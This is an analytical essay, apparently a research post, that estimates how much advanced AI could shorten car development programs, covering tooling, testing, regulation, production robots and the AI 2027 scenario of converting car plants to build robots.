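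The 16 months of engineering could also include work that AI speeds up less. Suppose technicians spend seven of those months building and testing prototypes while engineers finish the drawings. The prototypes don't delay the program now, but if the drawings took only 1.6 months, engineering would still take seven months because of the prototypes, and the program would take 33 months instead of 27.6. Similarly, if four of the 16 months are spent waiting for decisions that AI does not speed up, the program would take 31.2 months.

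Engineers build early prototypes because they don't fully trust their calculations. With better simulations, a carmaker could order some of its tools without waiting for a prototype, and use the prototypes to confirm the design while toolmakers work. Engineering is therefore on the critical path at first. Once it gets faster, only the engineering that physical work still has to wait for remains on that path.

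### Whether the other stages would get longer

Faster engineering could create queues at the foundries and test tracks. For a simple queue, in which jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

*wait = job length × u / (1 − u)*

where *u* is the share of the time that the shop is busy. If a foundry needs a week per job and is busy 80 percent of the time, a job waits four weeks. If carmakers send it an eighth more work, it is busy 90 percent of the time and the wait grows to nine weeks.

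Faster engineering doesn't by itself create more work for foundries. A company that launches four cars a year needs the same number of dies whether engineering each one takes 16 months or two months. Queues would grow only if companies used cheaper engineering to launch more models or versions, as Chinese carmakers have tended to do. Toolmakers could then add machines, though finding machines and skilled workers also takes time.

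Late design changes could have a similar effect. When a redesign costs almost nothing, stylists may ask for one after the toolmaker has cut the dies, and repeating the physical work could take up to 12 weeks. Managers can prevent this by enforcing a design freeze. They could freeze the design later than they do now and still launch earlier, because engineers would need less time before launch.

Companies may also use the gain for something other than a shorter cycle. In the 1990s, Western carmakers had better crash simulations than their Japanese rivals but still built as many prototypes. A company that can explore a design in a week may explore ten times as many designs and end up with a lighter or safer car, but finish no sooner. The premise that other stages would not absorb the gain therefore depends partly on what managers will want.

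### Fewer corrections, fewer parts, better sequencing

The calculation that ends at 20.3 months depends on better designs cutting tooling and validation time by a third. For tooling, this is possible without faster casting or machining. The 12 months might consist of ten weeks of die design, 30 of building and 12 of tryout. If AI designed the dies ten times faster and predicted springback well enough that toolmakers needed one correction loop instead of seven, design would take one week and tryout less than two. The total would fall from 52 weeks to about 33, a cut of slightly more than a third. However, this would require eliminating almost every correction, and toolmakers would still have to work with steel that varies from coil to coil.

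How much time advanced AI could save in validation depends on the test. The durability run in the earlier example takes 51.5 days on average, including repairs and repeats, but only 30 if nothing breaks, so designs that never broke would shorten it by about 40 percent. They would not shorten a test that has to include a winter.

Better predictions could also make it safer to start making tools early. In the earlier example of 20 drawings, if AI raised each drawing's chance of staying unchanged after early release from 90 percent to 99 percent, the chance that all 20 stayed unchanged would rise from 12 percent to 82 percent. A carmaker might then release drawings for nearly the whole body early instead of for a few panels.

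A build that needs fewer parts is less likely to be delayed by a late one. If a build needs 146 parts and each has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time, there is a 23 percent chance that they all will. With two large castings, the chance is 98 percent. The gain in lead time will be smaller than these percentages suggest, because a large casting needs a complex mold that is slow to make. Engineers already make such simplifications without advanced AI, but AI could help by comparing many more ways to divide a body into parts, including how long each tool would take to make.

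AI could also plan the work of crews in a stopped plant and revise the plan every hour. In the earlier body-shop example, crews who worked through four equal sections one after another finished in ten weeks. With *n* sections,

*weeks = 8 + 8/n*

With 16 sections, the crews would finish in 8.5 weeks. Better sequencing by AI can't reduce this below the eight weeks of installation unless installation itself gets faster. Much of the benefit might instead come from avoiding delays, for instance by detecting that a fixture will arrive late and sending the crew to another section.

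### Faults that appear only in hardware

The main objection to these indirect savings is that engineers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Qiu Jincao's teams, for example, still found many component problems in real winters after years of simulation.

One reply is that the industry has seen most such faults before, even if the team has not. An AI system with access to records from many launches could find that a seal of a certain shape had leaked on three earlier cars. Carmakers would have to keep those records in usable form and perhaps share them with suppliers.

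Even very effective AI would not remove the need for physical tests. If a car has 3,000 new parts and joints, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that only hardware reveals, engineers should expect three such faults and have a 5 percent chance of finding none. If AI makes each fault ten times less likely, the chance of finding none rises to 74 percent. Most programs would then avoid a round of corrections. But engineers can't know whether their program will avoid one until the test is over, so they would still have to run the test for its full length or accept the risk.

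Companies test cars both to find faults and to show that there are none. AI could do much of the work of finding faults. But to show that a seal survives a winter, a company must either test it through a winter or use a laboratory test and simulation that regulators and its own managers accept instead. They are likely to accept a substitute only after it has matched real results for several cars, and collecting those results could take years.

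### How much of the physical time is a choice

The physical stages are less fixed than the calculation assumes, because their length depends partly on how much companies are willing to spend. Suppose machining takes 14 of the 30 weeks needed to build dies, with two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week. Running the machines around the clock, seven days a week, would cut those 14 weeks to 6.7. Ford's crews worked such hours at Dearborn because each week without truck production cost the company so much.

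Clark and colleagues describe a trade-off between cost and lead time, and cite earlier research in which each further month saved cost more than the last. A carmaker might begin with weekend shifts, then rent extra machines, and finally pay two toolmakers to make the same die in case one runs late. Clark and colleagues estimate that delaying a very successful car can lose up to $1 million in profit per day, so a carmaker could spend up to about $30 million to launch one a month earlier without losing money. The limit would be far lower for an ordinary car.

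Advanced AI could change these choices indirectly. A company that wants to shorten a program first cuts the months that cost the least to remove. If AI has already removed most of the engineering months, the cheapest ones left to cut will be in tooling and installation, and the money saved on engineers could pay for the extra shifts. Competition would add to the pressure, since a 42-month program is harder to justify when rivals need 28 months. But more spending would hardly shorten some steps, such as cooling a casting, which a second foundry can't speed up.

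Risk tolerance matters most in testing. A company could already choose to skip the second winter, which would cut weather testing from about 15 months to about nine. AI would make that choice easier to justify if it could show which components do not need a second winter of testing.

Regulators can also limit how much automakers shorten validation. The Chinese draft rule would require a year of weather tests, so validation would take at least 12 months and the 20.3-month program would take at least 25.6 months. Faster engineering would still save 14.4 months, but the savings in validation would disappear.

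### Robots on the line

More capable robots could shorten the physical stages directly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. It picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives a success rate of 96 percent but notes that the companies did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line.

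If each of 60 cars an hour needed one such container, a 4 percent failure rate would mean about 19 wrong or missing containers in an eight-hour shift. Somebody would have to catch these errors before they affected the line. Automating this work may still be worthwhile for the carmaker, but it would save labor during normal production and not bring SOP forward.

To shorten a changeover, robots would have to do the work of riggers, electricians and toolmakers, which varies from station to station. If installing a fixture takes 20 steps, a robot that gets each step right 96 percent of the time but can't notice and correct its mistakes will install the fixture correctly only 44 percent of the time.

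The new model's results also vary widely between simple tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a mug off a hook in 75 percent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The previous model's success rates were 0, 29 and 0 percent. Robots are improving quickly, but current results don't support shortening the four months of installation and launch in the calculation.

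If robots learned these jobs, they could work through the night and enter areas that are unsafe for people, but they would have to share the same aisles and lifts. Even if installation and launch took a tenth as long as they do now, the 27.6-month program would still take 24 months.

### Converting car plants to build robots

The same reasoning applies to forecasts in which car plants switch to making robots. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems become better than top human experts at nearly all mental work by February 2028. In the scenario, robot design proceeds at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical" because companies still have to buy, assemble and transport equipment.

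According to the scenario, the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. An AI company starts converting factories in February 2028, and output is projected to reach a million robots a month by mid-year. That total covers all the new kinds of robot, including self-driving vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment. In the scenario's other ending, factories reach a million a month by the end of 2028.

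The paper says in a footnote that this would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. It considers this speed plausible because AI would direct everything, showing workers by phone where to install each piece and tracking every supplier's deliveries. As a precedent, it cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a large data center in about a tenth of the usual time, though it gives the claim little weight. The precedent also covers only some of the work, because a data center mostly contains equipment that suppliers already know how to make, whereas a robot plant needs tools for parts that nobody has made before.

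The stages of a car program carry over unevenly:

| Stage of a car program | Would a robot plant need it? |
|---|---|
| Market research and styling | Hardly, for robots that work in factories |
| Crash, emissions and road tests | No, except for self-driving vehicles |
| Durability tests | Yes, though buyers in a hurry may accept more failures |
| Tooling and tryout | Yes, but many parts are smaller than body panels |
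| Supplier approval and capacity | Yes, and some suppliers would have to grow many times over |
| Removal, installation and commissioning | Yes |
| Ramp-up | Yes, with a product that few workers have built before |

With the times in the 42-month example, tooling, installation and launch would take 16 months after the robot's design was finished, not counting pilot builds. The scenario allows four or five months. If installation and launch took a tenth of their usual time, about four months would be left for toolmaking and pilot builds. Smaller tools might make that possible for some parts, but the tools for every part would have to be ready by then.

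In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies could retool an American car plant in six to ten months. Their example is Ford's Louisville plant, for which they use the union representatives' forecast of eight to ten months. The plant is now due to be stopped for at least 15 months, though it may spend part of that time waiting for the new truck rather than retooling, so the example supports their estimate less than it appears to.

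Denain and Rivière also estimate that a robot factory would produce about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 vehicles a car factory produces. This supports the inference in *AI 2027* that a tenth of the car industry could make about 100,000 robots a month. But making a million humanoids a month would require slightly more floor space than the whole American car industry has. The scenario would need new factories, much denser ones, or a large share of smaller machines.

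Parts could run out sooner than floor space. A humanoid needs precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The report's typical design has six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, or about 42,000 a month. That is less than half of what the first converted plants would build. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, and consider five to ten million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume that people manage the expansion, so it could still be faster under AI direction. Their figures show what the AI would have to speed up, including the factories that make the reducers.

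The longer forecasts differ mainly on whether robots will help build more robots. In the Asterisk discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or more robots in use. At a steady million robots a month, the first 100 million would take over eight years to build. If output started at that rate and doubled every year, they would take less than three years.
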